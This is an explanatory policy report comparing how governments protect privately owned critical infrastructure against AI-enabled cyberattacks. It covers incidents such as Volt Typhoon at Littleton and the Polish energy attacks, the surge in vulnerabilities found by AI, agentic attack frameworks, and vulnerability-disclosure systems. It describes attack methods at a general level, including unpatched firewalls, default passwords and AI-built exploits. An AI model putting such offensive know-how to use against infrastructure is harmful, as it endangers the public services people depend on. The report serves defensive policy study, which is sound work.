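# How states defend privately owned critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks: national models compared

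## Why states defend infrastructure they do not own

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger life, the economy or national security. The list varies but includes power, water, telecoms, finance and health care. In market economies, companies own much of this infrastructure. The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs a system, chooses its software, hires its security staff and pays for both. But when a cyberattack cuts off heating or forces hospitals to cancel operations, people expect the government to act. Since the late 1990s, governments have created agencies, passed laws and offered free services to prevent such failures. AI systems that find software flaws quickly have made that work more urgent.

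### What counts as critical

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as physical and virtual systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a survey by the US Congressional Research Service. Federal agencies sort these systems into 16 sectors, including dams, food and commercial buildings. The UK's main law is narrower, covering transport, energy, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure, plus online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services.

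Listing critical infrastructure is harder than defining it. The US Department of Homeland Security had 160 key assets in its national database in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, when the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered subway stations one by one. By May 2021 a stricter priority list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier, yet officials and operators told congressional auditors that it was of little use. One reason they gave, which matters for AI-enabled attacks, is that a single flaw can affect many small sites at once, so the total harm can be national even though no one site is important enough for the list.

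Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector can bring free incident response, security software and threat intelligence (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the US government to extend this status to AI companies and their data centres.

### How much of it is private

Americans usually say that 85 percent of their critical infrastructure is privately owned, but nobody has ever established that figure. *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* (Rosenzweig 2022) traced it to a 2002 White House strategy that cited no source. Three George Washington University students advised by Rosenzweig then looked at ownership in energy, water and food, and found that the private share depends on what one counts. In Florida, private owners hold 77 percent of the utilities, but the other 23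 percent serve 92 percent of the people.

Security consultant Dale Peterson found in the study's state tables that public bodies supply water to 82 percent of Californians, 91 percent of New Yorkers and 95 percent of Texans, but only 38 percent of people in Delaware. By his quick estimate, public utilities supply water to more than 85 percent of Americans, the reverse of the famous figure for private ownership of critical infrastructure. In energy, however, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) puts the private share at more than 80 percent, according to the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*.

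Figures elsewhere are even vaguer. The UK Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy stated that the private sector owns and operates most British critical infrastructure, but gave no percentage. A former German interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, put the share in Germany at about 80 percent. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that national inventories show a large private share, but it also gives no number. In China, by contrast, the state controls all critical infrastructure, according to the R Street Institute's *Is It Really 85 Percent?*. For the Western countries, the evidence supports little more than the claim that most critical infrastructure is privately owned, with large differences between sectors, so no single percentage deserves much weight.

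### An attack on a small utility

The town of Littleton, Massachusetts, runs its own electricity and water utility. One Friday in November 2023, its manager, Nick Lawler, got a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. The caller said that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into about 200 critical infrastructure organisations, including Littleton's, and asked Lawler to click on a link. Lawler suspected a scam and remained doubtful until FBI and CISA agents came to his office the following Monday. He later described the events to the American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned utilities.

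The intruders had come in through a firewall, a device that filters traffic between a network and the internet. Its software contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break in with a working method or program called an exploit. In December 2022 the maker, Fortinet, had released a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. Jessica Lyons reported in The Register that the contractor who looked after Littleton's systems had still not installed it in August 2023. The group stayed inside for some 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, so it probably entered in early 2023, after the patch was released.

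The intruders stole information about the utility's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. These computers are often old and hard to patch, because patching may mean stopping the equipment. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* describes the presumed purpose as preparation for destructive action if a conflict broke out. It is unclear how close the group came to the controls. Lawler described a "flat" network, in which one administrator's password gave access to everything, but according to a summary by the research organisation MITRE, separated networks kept the attackers out of the operational technology.

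Littleton's customers lost neither power nor water. Attackers with similar access did damage in Poland on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each farm had a firewall from the same maker as Littleton's, and it allowed remote access without a second proof of identity. From the firewalls, the attackers logged in to the control equipment with factory-set passwords. They installed corrupted software on one common type of controller, which made it restart endlessly.

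Grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to erase the computers of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also reached a second heat plant through a private mobile data network.

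### Why operators spend less than society needs

Littleton's contractor left a free patch uninstalled for at least eight months. Carelessness is part of the explanation, but economists would also point to an externality, meaning that the costs of a failure fall on people outside the transaction. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), an impact assessment of a proposed law, puts this first among five market failures.

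Suppose a security measure costs an operator £1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious failure from 3 percent to 1 percent. A failure would cost the operator £20 million in repairs and lost sales, and would cost everyone else £200 million. The operator's expected saving is 2 percent of £20 million, or £400,000 a year, which is less than the measure costs. Society's expected saving, including the operator's, is 2 percent of £220 million, or £4.4 million a year. A well-run company that counts only its own losses will therefore turn down the measure, even though it is worth more than four times its price to society.

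The gap between the two sums can be large. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, and hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites an estimate by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add over £30 billion to government borrowing. Accidents show the same pattern. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at one gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to ask residents to turn down their heating, and car makers temporarily shut their factories.

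The department's other four failures concern knowledge and cooperation:

- A secure network benefits everyone connected to it, including those who paid nothing, so the market provides too little security.
- Customers cannot see how well a supplier protects itself.
- Operators often misjudge their own risks.
- Firms that depend on one another do not coordinate, although all would gain if they did.

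The department wrote this analysis to justify its own bill. Its evidence that voluntary measures fail comes largely from a survey of businesses in general, in which 72 percent called security a high priority but only 49 percent had done anything in the past year to identify risks. Power grid operators may well do better. Some companies also have strong reasons to invest, such as data centre operators, whose customers pay for reliability.

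According to Peterson, practitioners generally rank American water utilities, which are mostly public, well below the big private electricity and oil companies in security. If that is right, public ownership does not cure underspending. A small-town utility has a tight budget and few specialists whoever owns it. The case for state involvement therefore rests less on private ownership than on two conditions that often go with it: outsiders bear most of the harm, and the operator lacks the money or knowledge to prevent it. Who should pay is still an open question, and the Congressional Research Service regards it as one of the hardest to settle in practice.

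### Six degrees of state involvement

Governments have six broad ways of responding, which differ in how far the state reaches into the operator's business or beyond it.

1. Inform: the state tells operators about threats and flaws. After the Polish attack, CISA and the US Department of Energy urged American operators to study CERT Polska's findings and change factory-set passwords, as *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relates.
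2. Require: the law imposes standing duties. British operators of essential services must manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents to a regulator.
3. Supply: the state provides a defence itself. CISA scans utilities for vulnerabilities free of charge.
4. Order: an official tells an operator to do a particular thing now. The US Energy Secretary can order grid operators to take emergency measures once the government has declared a grid security emergency.
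5. Enter the operator's systems: government staff act inside the network, with or without consent. CISA's experts helped Littleton rebuild its network from scratch.
6. Act against the attacker: the state disables the computers from which an attack comes. With a court's permission, the FBI removed Volt Typhoon's malicious software from hundreds of American routers that the group had used to hide its traffic.

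The degrees are not ranked by severity. Entering a network at the owner's request imposes less on the owner than ordering it to switch the network off. The degrees also address different parts of the economic problem. Information helps an operator that misjudges its risk, but does little for one that understands the risk and considers it somebody else's. Duties and orders address the second case, provided the operator has people able to comply. Nobody on Littleton's staff could have built the new network, so an order alone would have achieved little. The Energy Secretary's emergency power might not have covered Littleton at all, because the law defines critical electric infrastructure as part of the bulk power system, which does not include Littleton.

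### The countries compared

The table lists the lead cyber defence agency in each jurisdiction, the main law, and the strongest power that law gives the state over operators.

| Jurisdiction | Lead agency | Civilian or intelligence | Main statute | Strongest power over operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA | Civilian | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act 2018, alongside sector laws | Energy Secretary's emergency orders, for the power grid only |
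| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre | Intelligence (part of GCHQ) | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Regulators' enforcement notices and fines; ministerial directions in the 2025 bill |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate, with the Department of Home Affairs as regulator | Intelligence | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Intervention in an operator's systems as a last resort |
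| Japan | National Cybersecurity Office | Civilian | Basic Act on Cybersecurity 2014; active cyber defence laws 2025 | Ministers' orders to operators that fail to report |
| European Union | ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Civilian | NIS2 Directive 2022 | Binding instructions from national authorities |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Civilian | BSI Act | BSI orders to correct security defects |
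| France | National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) | Civilian, under the prime minister | Defence Code, with cyber rules added in 2013 | Prime minister's binding measures in a major crisis |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | Civilian | Cybersecurity Act 2018 | Emergency measures on a minister's authority |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Civilian, a Party and state body | Cybersecurity Law 2016; critical information infrastructure regulations 2021 | Inspections, orders to correct, and emergency limits on network traffic |

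Lawmakers have amended several of these statutes since the years shown. The British row is the most likely to change, because the November 2025 bill would let ministers direct a regulator or an operator when national security requires it.

These jurisdictions are useful to compare because each differs from the others in a specific respect. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia are close allies that share intelligence. The United States gave the lead to a civilian agency, while the United Kingdom and Australia gave it to their signals intelligence services. An intelligence service knows more about attackers, but operators may hesitate to open their networks to it. Japan long relied on cooperation. In 2025 it passed laws that allow the police and armed forces to disable attackers' servers, but its powers over operators remain mild. The EU sets common minimum duties, and Germany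 and France organise the work under them differently. Singapore has one compact statute and few operators. In China the state controls the operators it regulates, which helps to separate the effects of ownership from those of legal power.

A national model is the mixture of the six degrees that a country uses, and no single law sets it out. Germany applies NIS2 through the BSI Act, but a separate 2026 statute covers physical protection of the same sites (PwC Legal, 2026). The American mixture relies on information and free services, and it can change without any change in the main statute. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in which officials and companies had held confidential talks, and it took more than a year to present a successor, according to FDD's *U.S. critical infrastructure protection*.

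## How AI changes the number of vulnerabilities and the speed of attacks

The failure at Littleton came at installation, the last of five stages that a vulnerability normally goes through. Someone discovers the flaw, someone checks that it is real and how much harm it could do, the maker writes a patch, the maker tells users about it, and each operator installs it. Until an operator installs the patch, an attacker with an exploit for the flaw can strike. AI has sped up discovery, validation and the building of exploits, but it has done much less to speed up installation.

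### More flaws found

Makers and researchers record most public vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by late September, and that experts projected 96,000 for the whole year. The projection may prove low, because at the summer's pace of more than 10,000 a month the year would end with about 100,000. But the growth began before AI systems could search code well by themselves. Annual submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds technical detail to the catalogue, rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and AI systems lacked that ability for most of the period.

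On 30 September 2026 Google's threat analysts published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a study that covers the first eight months of the year. The monthly figures below come from Greig's account of the study and from Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available.

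| Monthly number | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| High-risk vulnerabilities disclosed | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 10.5 (average for 2025) | 18 (average for January to August 2026) |
| Zero-days exploited | 8 (average for 2025) | 11 (average for January to August 2026) |

Google's analysts call a flaw high-risk if exploiting it would do notable, direct harm and no major obstacle stands in the way. Only 3 percent of the August disclosures met that standard. Researchers now report fewer low-risk flaws and more that allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a machine from a distance. Flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow this, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*.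 A handful of vendors, including the router software company Totolink and the database company Oracle, account for many of the disclosures, so a large vendor's publishing schedule can shift the total for a single month.

*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a sharper jump among well-known organisations. In June 2026 these organisations published about 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. This number is not comparable with Google's 350 because Google uses its own, stricter scale. The jump followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing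 so that they could search their own software for flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and could not confirm that Mythos was far better than earlier models at finding flaws. It found that high and critical disclosures from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the increase may have come from more searching, which finds more flaws even with an older tool. No available test could settle the question, because models already scored close to the maximum on those that measure discovery in source code.

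Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that older tools were already good. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had chosen to showcase, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over its code. Mythos Preview then gave them one real flaw, of low severity, and four false alarms, and their lead maintainer saw no sign that it had gone deeper than the earlier tools. However, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers, and the security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

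Whether better models or bigger budgets produced the spike in vulnerability reports matters little to operators, who receive the patches either way, but it matters more to governments. If money explains much of the spike, a well-funded attacker could find many of the same flaws with an ordinary model, and withholding the strongest model from the public would protect operators less than it seems to.

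### Exploits that took experts now take less

The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a description of one of 41 real flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code, and awards points for each of 16 steps towards full control. Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

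Some observers had found the two models equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to testers using an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to tests so easy that both models scored close to full marks. The results of Anthropic's own trials on real software are consistent with the index. Mythos Preview often produced exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models rarely did.

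Laboratory tests are less informative about attacks on guarded networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws to exploit. Its ranges for Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Models have improved since. On 1 December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest range AISI has built. Nobody had planted a flaw in that range for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

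### Checking reports and writing patches

The ability to write exploits also helps with validation, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms. The internet company Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both noticed the low rate, although curl's maintainers did receive four false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, which showed them which minor flaws to fix first.

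AI saves experts time but does not replace them. By early July, Project Glasswing claimed to have found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, many of which its partners had yet to disclose individually. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the product's maker and keeps it secret until a patch exists. Someone at the maker, or at a clearinghouse that checks and ranks reports for many makers, must read each report. A surge happens when valid reports, or attacks that use the flaws, increase faster than these people can handle them.

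AI has sped up the writing of patches at some large makers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He also said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. These organisations have many skilled developers. A small firm that makes pump controllers has fewer people to write patches and has to test them more carefully, because a faulty patch can stop physical equipment. Each new patch also adds to the operators' work.

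### The race between patch and attack

In March 2026, the Google-owned security company Mandiant estimated that attackers now exploit a vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch comes out, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's report draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

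The figure covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Google's researchers counted 141 of these among the vulnerabilities disclosed from January to August 2026, well under half a percent of the total. A mean can also hide a wide spread. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch, another 10 days before, a third 5 days after and a fourth 7 days after. The mean is seven days before the patch, but installing the patches promptly would still have stopped half of the attacks.

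AI cannot explain most of the fall either. The average dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had already occurred by 2024. Mandiant's investigations for the report ended on 31 December 2025, more than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The Google study of September gives a better view of what AI may have changed in 2026. If its totals include zero-days, attackers used about 2.5 already patched vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and about 7 a month in 2026, nearly three times as many. Zero-days rose by only about a third. The researchers concluded that fast attacks on known flaws drove the increase. They suggested that attackers may find it cheaper to have AI build an exploit by reading the announcement and comparing the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws, but they did not measure this.

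Notifying users of a vulnerability may have become more dangerous, because attackers can use the same notice that prompts an operator to install a patch to find the flaw. In early 2026 an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust software without human help. Within four days of public disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups had joined within seven days. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners. Greig's account does not establish that the attackers used AI to exploit the flaw.

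Seven days is a short time for an operator. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies. The advice suits an office network better than operational technology. Google's researchers found that 14 percent of the vulnerabilities exploited up to August affected edge and security appliances, such as the firewalls in Littleton and at the Polish wind and solar farms. An operator can usually patch a firewall without touching the equipment behind it, so it makes sense to start with these devices.

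Defenders could also use AI to install patches and repair networks, but they risk more if it fails. An operator whose tool crashes a server may cut off a town's water, whereas an attacker would lose only a little time. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He does not regard autonomous defence as mature enough to rely on.

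AI may favour defenders in the long run. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of Epoch AI's June study, argues that a shortage of experts has always limited the search for flaws to scattered parts of the code. AI can search code more thoroughly, and attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders have already found and patched. The paper still predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027 because patches reach users slowly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise warns that automated attacks will exploit years of underinvestment and repair backlogs. IAPS wants governments to expand programmes like Glasswing to operational technology.

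### More attacks, and AI's share in them

Until the autumn, officials saw many more vulnerabilities but no comparable rise in attacks. The Google study is consistent with this, because it counts distinct vulnerabilities exploited, not attacks. Attackers can use one vulnerability in a single attack or in thousands, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities can grow while the number of attacks stays flat.

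The NCSC's assessment had changed by 24 November, when *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security testers built these frameworks to probe clients' networks, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named six frameworks and identified Artex as the most prominent. Artex was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

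The NCSC says these tools are fast and cheap, search exhaustively and learn from failure. It also said that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are noisy and therefore easy for defenders to spot, although the agency warned that later versions may be stealthier. The number of attacks is therefore more worrying than their type. Operators with poor basic security are still at greater risk than before, because the tools can find in minutes a forgotten password that once would have gone unnoticed for years.

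The NCSC published a judgement without a count, so readers cannot check how large the rise was. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than 7. An eightfold rise is large enough to suggest that something real changed in October. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count measures only breaches, so it does not show how much of the rise is due to AI. One attack can also produce many reports. If attackers break into a supplier that holds data for a hundred companies, all hundred may have to report it.

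Investigators usually have to infer the use of AI because they see the attack but not how it was prepared. In May 2026, Google's analysts reported the first zero-day exploit that they believed criminals had developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based system administration tool. The analysts expressed high confidence, citing an invented severity score in the code, textbook formatting and unusually detailed help text (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such evidence is fairly good, but it works best against careless attackers. Stripping out the comments and tidying the code removes most of the clues, so counts based on them will miss some AI-assisted attacks. Investigators may also mistake a skilled team's fast, thorough attack for an AI-assisted one.

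On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). A month earlier, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The two statements are consistent if the forecast meant attacks that do serious damage, since attackers can target a sector without disrupting it. Even so, the warning suggests that governments have less time to prepare than the forecast implied.

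### A flaw that no single patch can remove

The same day, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found a different kind of weakness while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Even a product that implements a weak algorithm perfectly therefore has the weakness.

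The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They told the US government first, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had already disclosed that such discoveries existed. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). It remains unclear whether the discoveries only weaken some of the assumptions behind the algorithms or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

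Outsiders have interpreted the government's encryption warning differently. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who wrote that he had been briefed and told readers to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both Prince and these experts still advised organisations to replace their algorithms soon.

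Replacing an algorithm differs from patching at almost every stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already issued replacements, its post-quantum standards. Cryptographers designed these to withstand future quantum computers, using different mathematics that does not share the newly found weaknesses. But no single maker can deliver the fix, because every product that uses the old algorithm needs an update, and two devices can use the new one only if both support it. Where the encryption is built into the hardware, the operator may have to buy new equipment. The NSA warned that organisations which keep buying products without the new algorithms could face costly hardware replacement later.

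Secrecy about the affected algorithms keeps attackers from learning where to look, but it also keeps operators from knowing which of their systems are affected, so they have to search for every use of cryptography in their networks. In its guidance, the NSA tells the owners of classified and military systems to find and remove several cryptographic methods that the government does not approve, though it does not claim that anyone has broken them. For systems that cannot be upgraded yet, it suggests longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Speed also matters because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a new algorithm cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied.

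The new standards may themselves need replacing. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research on theoretical weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum algorithms. The company considers this work unrelated to the secret discoveries and of no practical consequence today, but thinks it lowers long-term confidence in the structured lattices that these algorithms use. The NSA has left the standards unchanged. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness means being able to swap algorithms quickly, rather than trusting any one of them. AI may find more weaknesses of this kind, so that ability is worth paying for when an operator next buys equipment.

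Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new cryptographic algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A US executive order of June 2026 set later deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures in the most important systems, and 2035 for federal agencies to complete the move. The two companies write much of their own software, but a small utility cannot start until its suppliers sell equipment that supports the new algorithms.

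## Receiving, checking and ranking vulnerability reports

Most people who find a vulnerability arrange its disclosure directly with the maker, without involving a government. A public coordinator takes part when that fails or when a flaw affects too many products for one maker to handle. In the United States, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988, more recently alongside CISA. In the summer of 2026, the US government added an AI clearinghouse, took over the reporting platform and changed how federal agencies rank flaws.

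### The path of a report

Suppose a researcher's AI tool finds a flaw in a small piece of code that six manufacturers have built into their pump controllers, and the researcher has heard of only one of them. If the researcher reports the flaw only to that manufacturer, its published patch would show attackers how to break into the other five products. A coordinator can look for all six manufacturers and have them publish their patches on the same day.

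CERT/CC will handle flaws that affect several makers. It also considers cases in which the flaw could do damage across a whole country, the finder wants to stay anonymous, or the maker needs a go-between to deal with the finder. It does the same when a maker has not replied for about two weeks or has fixed a critical flaw without clearly announcing it. CERT/CC has promised to respond to makers and finders within three days, though a patch may take much longer.

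From 2020 the researcher would have filed the report in VINCE, a web platform that CERT/CC hosted and CISA sponsored. On 17 September 2026 CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA planned to move active cases over within weeks and leave closed ones in the old system. The new platform has clearer reporting fields and automates part of the work of publishing advisories. It should also help CISA's staff identify the most critical reports (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). French asked CISA how the automation worked and what made the platform more secure, but had received no answer by publication.

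An analyst must then confirm that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it, before inviting the six makers into a case. In the old VINCE, all participants wrote on one shared page, and latecomers could read everything posted before they joined. CERT/CC chose this design because it is faster than having a coordinator carry messages between makers. If a maker does not respond, CISA's policy allows the agency to publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even without a patch. Coordinators put pressure on makers mainly through the prospect of publication, because American law does not generally require makers to write patches.

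The flaw gets a number in the CVE catalogue before it is published. Several hundred organisations, including many makers, can issue these numbers. The number lets a water utility with pumps from two of the six manufacturers see that both patches fix the same flaw. NIST then adds technical detail in its National Vulnerability Database. Since April 2026 it has prioritised flaws that attackers are exploiting and flaws in the software that matters most to the government, because it could not keep up with them all. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that the whole catalogue system needs structural change.

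### Which flaws come first

The best-known ranking is a severity score from 0 to 10, which measures how much harm a flaw could do and how easily attackers could exploit it. The score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, so CERT/CC and CISA share a non-numerical method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst asks whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how far the public depends on the affected system. The answers lead to a recommended action, which ranges from monitoring the flaw to fixing it immediately.

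CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, started in November 2021, applies only the first of these questions. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and users can take a clear action to address it. On 20 November 2026 CISA added four flaws, in products from VMware, Cisco, Apache and SAP. Three scored 9.8 for severity, but the SAP flaw scored only 6.5 (Trent 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*). An operator working down from the highest scores would have reached the SAP flaw after thousands of others that nobody was exploiting.

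The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Critical VMware, Cisco, and Apache Flaws as Espionage Attacks Emerge* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until 23 November to fix all four flaws. The three-day deadline came from Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a CISA order that requires civilian federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk. The 2021 directive that created the list usually gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw. The new directive followed the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems.

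CISA also stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) describes the decision as an attempt to help companies sort through the mass of AI-found flaws. The case for a short list is strong, because a utility with one technician can deal with the 18 or so flaws that attackers exploit in a month, by Google's count, but not with the thousands that makers disclose.

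CISA has no general power to impose the directive on private operators, though the law firm Wiley Rein recommends it to companies as a useful framework in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Even the agencies bound by the directive may struggle to comply. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that the list of exploited flaws has passed 1,600 entries and that agencies miss its deadlines. A flaw also joins the list only after attackers have used it, so the list protects only later targets. When attackers move within days, there may be many victims before the entry appears.

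### Gold Eagle

The June order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the President. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws so that people do not scan the same software twice, discover and validate flaws, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in and ranking reports, but did not say how many.

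Coordinated scanning matters because AI has made searching for flaws easier and more common. If ten banks point the same model at the same open-source library, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the volunteers who maintain the library will receive ten reports of each. The government wants to spread the searchers and their tools over as much software as possible, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would then rank and fix the flaws together, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

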